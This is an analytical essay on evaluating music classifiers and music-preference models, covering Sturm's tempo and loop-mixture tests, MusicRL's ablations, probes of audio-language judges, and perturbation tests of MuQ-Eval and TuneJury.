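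Sturm then stressed every second, third or fourth burst to create a simple metre. The waltzes are the only recordings in the dataset with three beats to the bar, so a system that had learned the waltz rhythm should have favoured "waltz" when every third burst was stressed. Sturm found no strong tendency to do so, and most labels stayed the same whichever bursts were stressed. These results would be weak evidence alone because bare noise is very unlike the training music, but they agree with the results from the real recordings.

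The last experiment used a generator much like DeepDrummer's, with random hits for four drums at four steps to the beat. To help the system recognise jives, Sturm used drum sounds typical of the dance, a tempo between 168 and 176 BPM, and a stressed kick at the start of each bar. The system labelled 447 of the 6,020 patterns with maximum confidence: 128 as jives, 122 as waltzes, 79 as tangos and the rest as the other four dances. Sturm inspected some of these 447 patterns and found it hard to hear the rhythms of the dances in them.

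These figures also suggest that tempo was not the system's only cue. Every pattern had a jive tempo, so a system using only tempo should have labelled nearly all of them jives, or perhaps waltzes, since Viennese waltzes are about as fast. The arrangement of the hits evidently affected the label, but apparently not in a way that matched the dances. DeepDrummer's loops all run at 120 BPM, so its critic could not use tempo as a shortcut, but it could still use the number of hits.

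### Asking people to name the genre

In the jive experiment, Sturm was the only judge of whether the confident choices sounded right. He had used independent listeners in an earlier study, *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012). For that study, he rebuilt two leading classifiers and trained them on GTZAN, a dataset of 1,000 excerpts in ten genres. They classified about 78% and 82% of held-out excerpts correctly.

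Sturm then used each system to select from random mixtures of music loops. Each mixture combined four of the 1,198 loops that come with Apple's GarageBand program, many of which are typical of a particular genre. A mixture qualified if the system assigned it a genre with high enough confidence, and about one in five did. Sturm took one qualifying excerpt per genre from each system, 20 in all.

Twenty people took the listening test after correctly naming the genres of ten real excerpts. They got an average of 1.85 out of 20 right on the systems' choices, where guessing would give 2, and nobody got more than 4. One system's reggae excerpt had a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country. The other system's rock excerpt had a walking acoustic bass, and 70% called it jazz.

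Like DeepDrummer's ranking, this test examines the items a model scores highest, but here people judged them without knowing the model's output. The listeners' errors also show which sounds people noticed but the systems had apparently given little weight.

Sturm expected critics to object that the mixtures were not real music, since a classifier could work well on ordinary songs and still be confidently wrong about odd combinations of loops. Sturm replies that testing only on real songs is like asking Clever Hans to add every pair of digits, when it would be better to ask which sums make five. The reply is fair if the aim is to find out what the system labels "reggae". But the test used only one excerpt per genre from each system, so it can't show that the systems used none of the features that make real reggae recognisable.

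In a second test in the same study, Sturm took a Western swing song that both systems had labelled country and passed it through filters that made some frequencies quieter. The change was often minor to a listener, but depending on the filter, one system gave the song any of the ten genre labels and the other gave it any of eight. Both systems depended heavily on the spectrum, unlike DeSPerF-BALLROOM, which depended on speed.

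### Whether tempo is a fair cue

A defender of DeSPerF-BALLROOM could argue that a good system for naming dances should use tempo, since tempo is part of what defines a dance. BALLROOM's creators called it one of the most important features for telling dances apart.

Sturm has four answers:

- Researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo as separate, and the dataset's creators designed rhythm features that do not change with tempo.
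- The official ranges decide which music is allowed in a competition, and do not define the styles.
- The dataset's stated purpose was to teach systems rhythmic patterns, so accepting tempo instead moves the goal after the fact.
- A system that can't recognise the rhythms is of little use to someone who wants to find or compose music with them.

The second answer is the least convincing, because tempo is part of the difference between a waltz and a Viennese waltz. The fourth seems the strongest, since it depends on what a user needs rather than on the definition of a dance. A cha-cha that speeds up by 3.7 BPM keeps the same pattern of beats, and probably few dancers would take it for a tango, though Sturm did not test this with listeners. Di Giorgi, Mauch and Levy note in *Downbeat Tracking with Tempo-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* that people can find the first beat of a bar at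 tempos they have never heard, while conventional networks learn rhythms at the tempos in their training data. Their network is designed to learn rhythmic patterns independently of tempo.

Tempo therefore helps identify ballroom dances but is not enough on its own, and it would be much less useful outside ballroom. *Tempo as the Stable Cue* (2025) finds that tempos within a single genre typically range from 60 to 200 BPM in AIST++, a dataset for generating dance movements from music.

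The link between tempo and label may not fully explain the sensitivity to stretching either. Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015), in *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, rebuilt the system that won the 2013 contest and trained it on the contest's data, the Latin Music Database. This dataset is about 4.5 times the size of BALLROOM, and its genres seem less closely tied to tempo. Yet tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly lowered or raised the system's performance. They conclude that the system relied on low-level features of absolute time, such as the exact length of a repeating sound, which change when the music is sped up or slowed down.

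Faults in the Latin data may have contributed. In *Faults in the Latin Music Database and With its Use*, Sturm (2015) found that at least 220 of the database's 3,227 tracks were copies of others, some at a slightly different speed. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can get the label right by matching exact timings. But the copies he found make up less than 7% of the tracks, so they could account for only a small part of the system's success.

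### How researchers test music classifiers now

Sturm's criticism has had little effect on how researchers usually evaluate these systems. *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition* (Green, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 560 publications, nearly all from 2013 to 2022. Of the 545 with experiments, 514 (94%) compared a system's labels with those in a dataset, slightly more than the 91% in a survey of earlier work, and 264 used no other kind of test. Only five examined what a system composes or selects, as Sturm did in 2012, and one of those five was the study of DeSPerF-BALLROOM.

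Green and colleagues found no publication that disputes the argument against relying on label matching, but only 17 that cite it and whose experiments it meaningfully influenced. Sturm, a co-author, made most of the criticism, so a neutral reader might have counted a few more. The numbers for GTZAN depend less on judgement. Sturm catalogued its faults in 2012, but 188 of 250 later papers that reported accuracy on it did not mention them.

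Some later work is more careful. *On the validity of employing ChatGPT for distant reading of music similarity* (2024) found that ChatGPT's ratings of musical similarity correlate moderately with people's ratings. But it advises against using language models to study music in this way, because it is nearly impossible to tell what the ratings measure. *Music Genre Classification using Large Language Models* (2024) warns about the duplicates and wrong labels in GTZAN but still uses the dataset.

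Other papers still draw broad conclusions from accuracy. *Music Genre Classification* (2026) trained several classifiers on Nepali music, and the best got 84% right across eight genres. It compares this with the 80–90% typical of leading systems on GTZAN and infers that the network's design generalises well to non-Western music. The accuracy shows that the design can learn to reproduce Nepali genre labels, but the network could be doing so from the instruments, the tempo or the recording quality.

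## MusicRL and audio-language judges: removing or swapping part of the input

In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) studied a reward model trained on 300,000 user choices between pieces of generated music. To learn what the users had been listening for, they removed part of the model's input, a method called input ablation.

### The reward model

MusicRL is a version of MusicLM, Google's text-to-music generator, that Google DeepMind trained further to suit people's tastes, using choices collected on a public website. Users wrote a prompt describing some music, received two 20-second clips, and could give a trophy to the better one. The site did not tell users what to listen for, and Cideron and colleagues kept only the choices of people who had played both clips.

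The reward model takes the prompt and one clip and gives a score. Cideron and colleagues built it from a copy of MusicLM, because a reward model trained from scratch did no better than guessing. They trained it on 285,000 of the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On the other 15,000, it scored the preferred clip higher 60% of the time.

The choices are hard to predict, so that figure is better than it sounds. Members of the team listened to 156 of the pairs and picked the user's favourite only 60% of the time. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the exact match between the two figures is partly luck.

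A model can also score higher than the rate at which individuals agree with each other, because it can learn what most people prefer and ignore personal quirks. If the team's tastes were typical, a model that always picked the majority's choice would score between 60% and 72%. It would score 60% if everyone agreed on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 72% if every pair had a favourite that 72% of people chose. The reward model may therefore have missed some of the preferences that users shared.

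### Removing the prompt and shortening the clips

Cideron and colleagues considered three reasons for choosing a clip: it matches the prompt, it has good sound quality, or it has musicality, by which they mean its general appeal as music. They scored the match to the prompt with MuLan, a model that measures how closely a recording fits a description, and sound quality with a model trained on people's ratings of sound quality alone. They checked how often each score picked the clip that the user preferred. They also retrained the reward model without the prompt and on shorter clips.

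| Predictor | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward model | 60% |
| Reward model retrained without the prompt | about the same |
| Reward model retrained on 3 to 5 seconds of audio | 56% |
| Sound-quality score alone | 53.3% |
| Text-match score alone | 51.6% |

Cideron and colleagues argue that sound quality stays fairly even throughout a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. Since accuracy fell with shorter clips, they reason, users must have responded to something else as well. They conclude that preferences depend on more than text match and sound quality. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that preferences "strongly correlate with musicality", although they never measured musicality directly.

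### Whether users respond to more than these two

The conclusion about text match is fairly well supported. Both clips in a pair were generated from the same prompt, so the prompt can help a reward model only when one clip fits it better than the other, and a reward model without access to the prompt did just as well. Users may still care about the prompt, since both clips may usually fit it about equally well.

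The argument about sound quality is weaker. The full model beats chance by 10 points, and the model given only a few seconds of audio beats chance by 6. More than half of what the reward model learned is therefore available in a short excerpt. But a short excerpt contains much more than sound quality. At 120 beats per minute, three seconds hold six beats, which is enough to hear the instruments, the groove and perhaps a change of chord. The 6 points could come from rhythm, low-level features, or both.

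The 4 points that disappear are also ambiguous. A longer clip helps even a model that is deaf to long-range structure, because it offers more chances to catch a wrong note or a burst of distortion. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, report a test of another music reward model that bears on this. The model normally scores the first 120 seconds of a clip. They tried it on pairs from Music Arena, a website where people compare generated music, and looked separately at clips of different lengths:

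| Input to the model | 1–2 minute clips (531 pairs) | Longer clips (600 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 seconds | 81.1% | 67.3% |
| First 10 seconds | 64.2% | 59.5% |
| Average score of separate 10-second pieces | 75.7% | 67.0% |

Averaging recovered about two thirds of the loss for the shorter clips and nearly all of it for the longer ones, although the model never received more than ten seconds of audio at a time. If MusicRL's reward model behaves similarly, much of its 4-point drop came from receiving less music rather than from losing the structure. Retraining it on full-length clips with their segments in random order would have separated these two effects.

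Listeners may not hear much long-range structure either. In Ma and colleagues' own dataset, listeners played each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds, while the median clip lasted 30 seconds. Their labels can contain little information about how a piece develops after they stopped listening.

The 53.3% for sound quality probably understates how much it matters, because the score imperfectly predicts what people would say and two clips from the same generator may differ little in quality. When Cideron and colleagues trained MusicLM to score higher on the user reward model, the average sound-quality score rose from 3.5 to 4 out of 5 and text match fell slightly, so the reward model evidently gives higher scores to something that accompanies better sound. They also trained a version of MusicLM on only the text-match and sound-quality scores. Listeners preferred it to the original in 83% of the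 comparisons that had a winner, against 74% for the version trained on users' choices. These listeners were selected raters told to consider text match and sound quality, so they may not resemble the users, but the two properties clearly matter to some people when the differences are large.

The reward model beats both scores by a wide margin, so the users' choices must contain information that neither score captures. That information could be about musicality, but it could also be about loudness or a preference for certain instruments.

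It could even involve the same two properties in combination. Distortion might count against a lullaby but in favour of a grunge track, in which case neither sound quality nor the prompt alone would predict much. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found this kind of effect in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

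A model that saw only the second sentence got 70.1% right, and adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. The model had learned, for example, that "camera" in the first sentence and "crying" in the second usually meant a contradiction, presumably because people smile for cameras. For MusicRL, the results of retraining the model without the prompt suggest that a large effect from similar pairings between prompt and audio is unlikely, but the model could still rely on a combination of features within the audio.

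### Ablation with and without retraining

Cideron and colleagues retrained their reward model after each removal, whereas Ma and colleagues gave shorter excerpts to a model that was already trained. These procedures can give very different results. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a uniform colour. A standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, but the original classifier could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

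Ablation with retraining measures how well a model of that design can predict the labels from the remaining input. It does not show what the original model used, because the retrained model may rely on different features. Suppose that harsh sounds and clumsy rhythms both predict a listener's dislikes, and a model has learned only about harshness. If someone filters out the harshness and retrains, the new model may learn about rhythm and do just as well, even though the first model relied on harshness. Similarly, the stable accuracy without the prompt shows that MusicRL's reward model did not need the prompt to reach that accuracy, but the original model may still have used it.

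*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) shows how misleading that inference can be. It used the same kind of sentence task as Feng and colleagues. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70% right, against 91% for a model that saw both, so the full model could have done quite well while mostly ignoring the first sentence. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 edited examples from two datasets by taking examples that a simple model could solve and rewriting the context so that the right answer changed. The full model gave the new answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, and in 42% for the eighth. It had learned to use the context even though it could have learned a shortcut from its training data.

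Ablation without retraining tests the model that people will use, but the altered input can be unfamiliar enough to make the model fail for reasons unrelated to what was removed. Srikanth and Rudinger largely avoided this by replacing the original sentence with another ordinary one instead of leaving a gap. A researcher can do the same with music by swapping one clip for another.

### Four tests of judges that mark music

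Audio-language models are language models that also accept sound. Developers now prompt them to score generated music without first training them on human ratings. Researchers therefore have no labels to retrain on and have to test the finished model.

In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested five open-weight audio-language judges on the clips from *MusicEval* (2025), a dataset of 2,748 clips by 31 generators. Five experts had rated each clip for overall musical impression and for how well it matched its prompt. The judges rated the same two qualities from 1 to 5.

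To measure agreement, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks put the clips in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For musical quality, the judges' correlations with the experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. A single expert's correlation with the average of the others was 0.61. The four probes then examine where the judges' modest agreement comes from. These are the results for quality:

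| Judge | With audio | Without audio | Swap: weight on clip played | Swap: weight on clip replaced | Same position chosen in both orders | Range over three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 95% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 69% | 0.03 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 99% | 0.22 |
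| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25% | 0.12 |

In the **no-audio** condition, the judge receives the prompt and the question but no clip. The judge can still agree with the experts to some extent, because some prompts lead to better music whichever generator is used. To measure how much agreement this allows, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted each clip's mark from the experts' marks for other generators' clips with the same prompt. The predictions correlated with the actual marks at 0.08 for quality and 0.19 for prompt match. None of the five judges did significantly better than this for quality, and all did much worse for prompt match (0.02 to 0.07).

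The results for quality were about as low when the instructions said that no audio was available, and when the judge heard 30 seconds of silence. This suggests that the low results weren't just an odd reaction to expecting a clip and getting none. Silence alone would have been a doubtful control, since Foo, Yang and colleagues (*All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, 2026) warn that it can itself affect a model's answers.

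Foo and colleagues found that text was much more useful in multiple-choice tests about sound. Eight audio-language models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without any audio. Guessing alone gets about a quarter of the answers right, so the models kept a smaller share, 29% to 45%, of their accuracy above chance. One question asked for the source of a "moo" sound, which can be answered from the text alone, whereas it is seldom possible to tell from a music prompt how well a generator followed it.

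**Same-prompt swap.** The judge hears another generator's clip for the same prompt, of nearly the same length. Both the prompt and the clip are ordinary, so this probe avoids the unfamiliar input. After 2,327 swaps, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the formula

judge's mark = a × (experts' mark for the clip played) + b × (experts' mark for the clip it replaced),

with all marks on a common scale. A judge that listens should have a large a. A positive b is possible even though the judge never heard the replaced clip, because the two clips share a prompt and some prompts produce better music.

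For prompt match, all five judges' scores clearly tracked the clip they were given. For quality, a was significantly larger than b only for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's quality scores showed no sign of tracking the clip.

A judge whose ratings depend on the clip might only be recognising the characteristic sound of a good or bad generator. *MusicEval* reports that quality is fairly consistent within a generator and varies much more between generators. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared only clips from the same generator, adding the audio still raised every judge's agreement with the experts, by 0.05 to 0.23 for quality. The judges therefore used relevant information in the audio besides the generator's identity, though it is unclear from these figures whether that was rhythm, harmony or the recording.

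In the order-swap test, the judge picks the better of two clips for the same prompt, then picks again with the order reversed. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* that a judge that always picks the same position will agree with the experts half the time. Its accuracy therefore looks like guessing, even though its choice depends only on position. Music Flamingo chose the second clip both times in 99% of 600 pairs.

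If a judge used position only to break ties, it should pick the same position less often when the experts' marks for the two clips are further apart. Qwen3-Omni's rate fell from 30% in the pairs with the closest marks to 19% in those with the largest gap, while the rates for the four smaller judges hardly changed.

A model that habitually prefers the second clip can still respond to the music. Music Flamingo's confidence in the second clip varied with the clips, and when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged its preferences over both orders, the result agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs, almost as many as Qwen3-Omni's 67%. The reward models of Cideron and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues avoid this position bias because they score each clip separately.

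To test the effect of wording, each of five judges rated the same 300 clips under three versions of the question. The control is how much the judges differ from one another under a single version. For quality, the best and worst judges' correlations were 0.20 apart. Rewording the question changed Music Flamingo's correlation by 0.22, and the effect of wording was clearly smaller than the spread between judges for only one judge. On all 2,748 clips, Music Flamingo's correlation was 0.21 when asked to rate the overall musical quality and 0.00 when asked to act as an expert critic and score the overall musical impression. Wording mattered less for prompt match, where Qwen3-Omni's correlation stayed at 0.34 or 0.35. A judge's sensitivity to music can thus depend on the wording of the question, which makes general claims about what the model responds to risky.

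### The prompt as a shortcut

The test without audio suggests that the prompt alone gives the judges very little information about quality, but it can still affect how they score the music. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired clips with the wrong prompts, Qwen3-Omni's scores for prompt match fell by 1.57 points on the five-point scale, as they should. Its scores for musical quality also fell, by 1.05 points, although the music was the same. The smaller judges' quality scores fell by at most 0.11. Feng and colleagues warned about this kind of combined effect, which neither removing the audio nor looking at the prompt alone would have exposed.

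Among clips from the same generator, Qwen3-Omni's quality marks also followed the experts' marks for prompt match (a weight of 0.37) far more than their marks for quality (0.07). Much of its correlation with the experts' quality marks, the highest among the judges, therefore seems to come from measuring prompt match. This is possible because the experts' marks for prompt match and quality are closely correlated, at 0.74.

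Speech judges rely on text most when the sound is hard to interpret. Park and colleagues gave six judges recordings with false labels that supposedly came from an expert classifier. When the labels named the speaker's emotion, five of the six judges identified the emotion correctly at most 10% of the time. When the labels named the language, which most of the judges could easily identify from the audio alone, four of the six were still right at least 97% of the time.

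Ma and colleagues found that the prompt also helps a reward model trained on human choices. In their dataset, people chose the more musical of two clips made from the same prompt, which could include lyrics and a reference recording as well as text. Their model predicted 75.6% of the choices in a 500-pair test set. A version trained and used without the prompt predicted 70.2%.

The reference recordings account for the whole improvement. On the 250 pairs with a recording, the prompt raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.8%. On the other 250, accuracy was slightly lower with the prompt (70.4%) than without it (71.6%). This fits the result from MusicRL, where the prompt was only text and removing it made no difference.

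Ma and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people cannot fully separate musicality from the request. A listener who would normally hear a muffled recording as faulty may hear it as a stylistic choice after reading a prompt for "lo-fi" music. In that case, a model that uses the prompt reflects how the listeners judged the clip. The second is that the prompt gives the model a shortcut. The prompt used to generate the clip indicates what it should sound like, which makes flaws easier to detect than from the audio alone.

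The same clip won on both musicality and prompt match in 82% of the votes, even though raters were told to judge the two separately. A model could therefore also use a simpler shortcut, predicting musicality quite well by measuring how closely each clip resembles the reference recording.

The existing labels are not enough to choose between these explanations, because every rater read the prompt before listening. Researchers could ask a second group to compare the same clips without seeing the prompt. If the prompt no longer helped predict their choices, the first explanation would be the better one. If it helped just as much, the model would be using the prompt as a clue to qualities that people hear without reading it.

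## MuQ-Eval and TuneJury: damaging the audio and watching the score

A perturbation test changes only one property of a clip, so it could in principle separate rhythm from sound more precisely than removing part of a model's input does. MuQ-Eval and TuneJury, two preference models for generated music released in 2026, both come with perturbation tests. Heavy noise reliably lowers both models' scores, while changes in pitch and tempo have no consistent effect on MuQ-Eval's. These results don't settle whether the models respond to rhythm, because the pitch and tempo changes leave the structure of the music intact and neither team asked listeners to rate the altered clips.

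### A small head on a frozen encoder

Rated music is scarce, so many recent preference models start from an encoder, a large network already trained on unlabelled music. Developers freeze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed, and train a small network called the head to turn its output into a score.

MuQ-Eval's encoder, which has about 310 million parameters, comes from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MuQ*. It learned by predicting codes that summarise the spectrum of hidden parts of a recording. A different team, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026), in *MuQ-Eval*, added the head. Their model scores a clip as follows:

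1. Run ten seconds of audio through the encoder, which outputs 50 vectors per second, each a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. Combine these 500 vectors h(i) into one weighted average, z = Σ a(i) h(i). The weights are a(i) = exp(w·h(i)) / Σ exp(w·h(j)), where w is a vector learned in training.
3. Pass z to the head, which has one hidden layer of 256 units and outputs the predicted mark.

Only about a million parameters need training, and the loss is the squared error between the predicted mark and the experts' average.

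The encoder limits what the head can respond to. If two clips produce the same z, any head will give them the same score, however many ratings it trains on. If a property affects z only faintly, the head may need more ratings than anyone has collected to learn that property's effect on ratings.

Like an average of MFCCs, the weighted average ignores order. Ignoring order loses less information here, because MuQ uses the surrounding music to compute each vector. A vector can therefore reflect the beat around it, and that information can survive the averaging.

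MuQ's vectors do contain information about beats and key. In *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the frozen output of several encoders. With MuQ, the classifiers scored 90.1 out of 100 for locating beats, on a measure that counts both missed beats and false alarms, and 63.2 for identifying the key.

### How well MuQ-Eval predicts the experts' marks

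Zhu, Chen and Li trained and tested the model on MusicEval, the dataset that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used for their audio-language judges. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the experts' marks for musical impression was 0.838 across clips and 0.957 across the 31 generators. The correlation is higher across generators because each generator's score is an average over about a dozen clips, which cancels out many of the errors on single clips.

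Every generator supplied clips for both training and testing, so a model could do quite well by recognising each generator's characteristic sound. MuQ-Eval does much worse on unfamiliar material. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PAM, a set of 500 clips from four other sources of generated music and one of real music, and its correlation with the musicality ratings was only 0.50. Different raters may account for part of the drop, but the five other models tested scored between 0.54 and 0.70. The best of them also used a MuQ encoder, with a head trained on different ratings, so the encoder does not explain MuQ-Eval's lower score.

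Replacing MuQ with a smaller encoder, MERT, reduced the correlation across generators from 0.957 to 0.946. That drop is smaller than the 0.02 that Zhu and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful change, and the MERT version also used a different training method. They still call the choice of encoder the dominant factor.

MuQ-Eval also found that its model needs few rated clips. With 150 training clips, the frozen version reached a correlation of 0.685 across clips, and a version with small trainable additions to the encoder reached 0.761. The paper suggests that one listener could get a personal evaluator by rating a single artist's songs. This is similar to DeepDrummer, which used 80 ratings per person, but the suggestion seems optimistic. Each score in MusicEval averages five experts' ratings, and the clips range from near-random noise to professional-sounding music.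 One person's ratings of one artist's songs would be noisier, and the songs would be harder to tell apart.

### Four kinds of damage

For the perturbation test, Zhu and colleagues took 114 of the highest-quality clips and altered each in four ways at three strengths. They used a variant with the trainable additions to the encoder, which predicts the experts' marks about as well as the frozen model. The table gives the share of pairs in which the altered clip scored lower than the original:

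| Change | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 97% | 84% | 52% |
| Added noise | 99% | 89% | 39% |
| Pitch shift | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| Tempo stretch | 58% | 49% | 46% |

Severe compression means 32 kilobits per second, and severe noise has a tenth of the music's power. Zhu and colleagues do not say how much they changed the pitch and tempo, which makes those rows harder to interpret.

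If an alteration were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the share in 114 pairs would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 114), or 4.7 percentage points. About 95% of such tests would give a result between 41% and 59%. All six results for pitch and tempo are in this range, but 114 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 58% for severe tempo stretch is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 67%.

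The 39% for mild noise is just outside the range, which suggests that a little noise may raise the score. Zhu and colleagues propose that the model associates subtle noise with production effects in highly rated clips. But eight of the twelve results are near 50%, and if the true rate were exactly 50% for all eight, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least one result this far from 50%. It would be worth repeating the test on the other clips before looking for an explanation.

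A more basic problem with concluding that the model is insensitive to pitch and tempo is that the percentages show only the direction of each change, not its size. A share of 50% could mean that the scores barely moved. It could also mean that transposing the music raised half the scores by a full point and lowered the other half by as much, so the model would be very sensitive to pitch but not in a consistent direction. Sturm's dance classifier was badly unstable under small tempo changes, which corrected its errors as readily as they caused new ones. The average absolute change in score would distinguish the two cases, and Zhu and colleagues must have had the numbers to compute it.

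### Whether a transposed clip should score lower

Zhu and colleagues describe pitch shift and tempo stretch as musical-structural distortions, and list the model's failure to penalise them as a limitation. I don't think either distortion is structural. Shifting every note up by two semitones keeps the melody, chords and rhythm, and singers routinely transpose songs to suit their voices. Stretching the tempo, as in Sturm's tests, also keeps the rhythm. A test of structure needs to rearrange the parts of the music, and neither change does that.

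Sturm considered it a fault if a tempo change altered a classifier's label, while Zhu and colleagues consider it a fault if a tempo change doesn't lower a preference model's score. Both could be right, since one model labels dances and the other scores quality, but Zhu and colleagues' expectation needs evidence from listeners. A large tempo change probably makes some pieces worse and might improve others.

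The missing control is a blind test in which listeners hear each original and its altered version in random order and choose the better one. MuQ-Eval's results for pitch and tempo would be correct if listeners chose the original about half the time, but if they chose it 90% of the time, the model would be missing something that people care about. The test would also help with mild MP3 compression, where the model's 52% may reflect damage that nobody can hear. It matters less for severe noise, because few people would dispute that such noise makes ordinary music worse.

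Software that shifts pitch or tempo can smear drum hits and make voices sound artificial, especially with large changes. If listeners rejected the severely stretched clips, they might be reacting to these flaws rather than to the new tempo. Where a score exists, regenerating the music from it at the new tempo would avoid the problem.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to MuQ's pre-training, which they say makes it invariant to pitch and tempo by design. But classifiers that Gu and colleagues trained on MuQ's output recovered a good deal of information about beats and keys. MuQ was also trained to predict codes that describe the spectrum, and transposing a recording changes its spectrum, so nothing obvious in the training would make MuQ ignore transposition. Averaging could still remove some of this information before it reaches the head. A simpler explanation is that the experts did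 not consistently give higher marks to particular keys or tempos, so the head had no such preference to learn.

### TuneJury's training and accuracy

TuneJury uses the same design with different components. Its head takes 2,048 numbers from three frozen sources: MERT's description of the audio, CLAP's description of the audio, and CLAP's description of the prompt. CLAP is a model trained to match recordings with text. According to the TuneJury website, MERT's description is averaged over the whole clip, while CLAP's audio description covers one ten-second window. The head has 2.8 million parameters and is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

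Kim and colleagues combined human judgements from four public datasets:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12,480 | 67.4% |
| SongEval | 2,491 | 90.8% |
| MusicPrefs | 2,012 | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | 571 | 80.0% (20 pairs) |
| All | 17,554 | 70.9% |

The overall figure comes from 2,035 held-out pairs, so its margin of error is about ±2 points. Accuracy on the SongEval pairs is high partly because Kim and colleagues built them from individual ratings and kept only pairs in which the two songs' average marks differed by at least half a point. For comparison, two of the researchers labelled 30 other pairs from Music Arena without seeing the votes. One agreed with the public's choice on 19 pairs and the other on 21.

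They also retrained the head on parts of its input. It reached 51.5% accuracy with the prompt alone, close to guessing, and 70.5% with CLAP's audio description alone, about the same as the full model. Adding MERT therefore made no clear difference to accuracy on these pairs, although the full model may still use it.

TuneJury's accuracy depends a good deal on which generators made the music. It was only 53.7% on 799 Music Arena pairs from February and March 2026, which included generators absent from training. Kim and colleagues added one number per generator to correct for scores that were uniformly too high or too low. Fitting these numbers to 100 of the new pairs raised accuracy by about 5 points. Some of the errors therefore applied to a generator's whole output, as we would expect if TuneJury responded partly to the way a generator sounds. The correction did not carry over to pairs from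 April, where the uncorrected model was already 64% accurate.

### Noise, silence and pure tones

Kim and colleagues then tried ten-second inputs that are not music at all, leaving the prompt empty:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| White noise, at four loudness levels | −3.90 to −4.59 |
| Pink noise, which has less treble | −2.32 |
| Brown noise, which has less still | −1.99 |
| Silence | −1.05 |
| Pure tone, 110 Hz | −2.83 |
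| Pure tone, 220 Hz | −3.03 |
| Pure tone, 440 Hz | −1.19 |
| Pure tone, 880 Hz | −0.50 |
| Pure tone, 1,760 Hz | −0.07 |
| Real music, average of 20 clips | −0.18 |

White noise scored far below music even when it was very quiet, so the low scores are not just a response to loudness. The noises with less treble scored better, which resembles the penalty on harsh high frequencies that Alain and colleagues suspected in DeepDrummer's critic. But pure tones mostly scored better as they got higher, so TuneJury cannot simply be penalizing high frequencies.

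TuneJury scored a steady 1,760 Hz tone, with no rhythm, melody or harmony, slightly above the average piece of real music. A clip can therefore get a respectable score without having any structure. Pure tones are very unlike the training clips, though, so this result does not mean that TuneJury ignores structure when it scores ordinary music. Kim and colleagues propose using the score as a coarse filter for datasets, but a threshold that let through the average piece of real music would also let through this tone.

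More realistic tests added white noise to eight clips of real music. The columns give the ratio of music to noise in decibels, where 40 dB means that the music has 10,000 times the power of the noise and 0 dB means that they are equal:

| | Clean | 40 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | −0.10 | −0.36 | −0.72 | −1.25 | −1.79 | −2.62 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these TuneJury averages give the clean version a 56% chance of winning against the 40 dB version and a 93% chance against the 0 dB version. Even the faintest noise lowered TuneJury's mean, whereas mild noise tended to raise MuQ-Eval's score. Cutting off the clips' peaks also lowered TuneJury's mean steadily, to −2.43 in the most extreme case.

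### Playing the music backwards

When Kim and colleagues played the same eight clips backwards, TuneJury's mean score fell from −0.10 to −0.74. They conclude that it captures "musically meaningful temporal structure beyond the global power spectrum."

Playing a recording backwards leaves the total energy at each frequency unchanged, so a model that used only the average spectrum would give both versions the same score. TuneJury gives the reversed version a lower score, which shows that it responds to how the sound changes over time.

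But reversal changes more than the rhythm. A piano note starts suddenly and fades, so a reversed one swells and then stops abruptly. Drum hits change in the same way, and echoes come before the sounds that caused them. A steady beat stays steady when reversed because the gaps between hits are equal, so for much popular music, reversal probably alters the character of individual notes more than the rhythm. Melodies and chord progressions also run backwards. The fall in score could come from any of these changes, or just from reversed audio being unlike the normal recordings the encoders were trained on.

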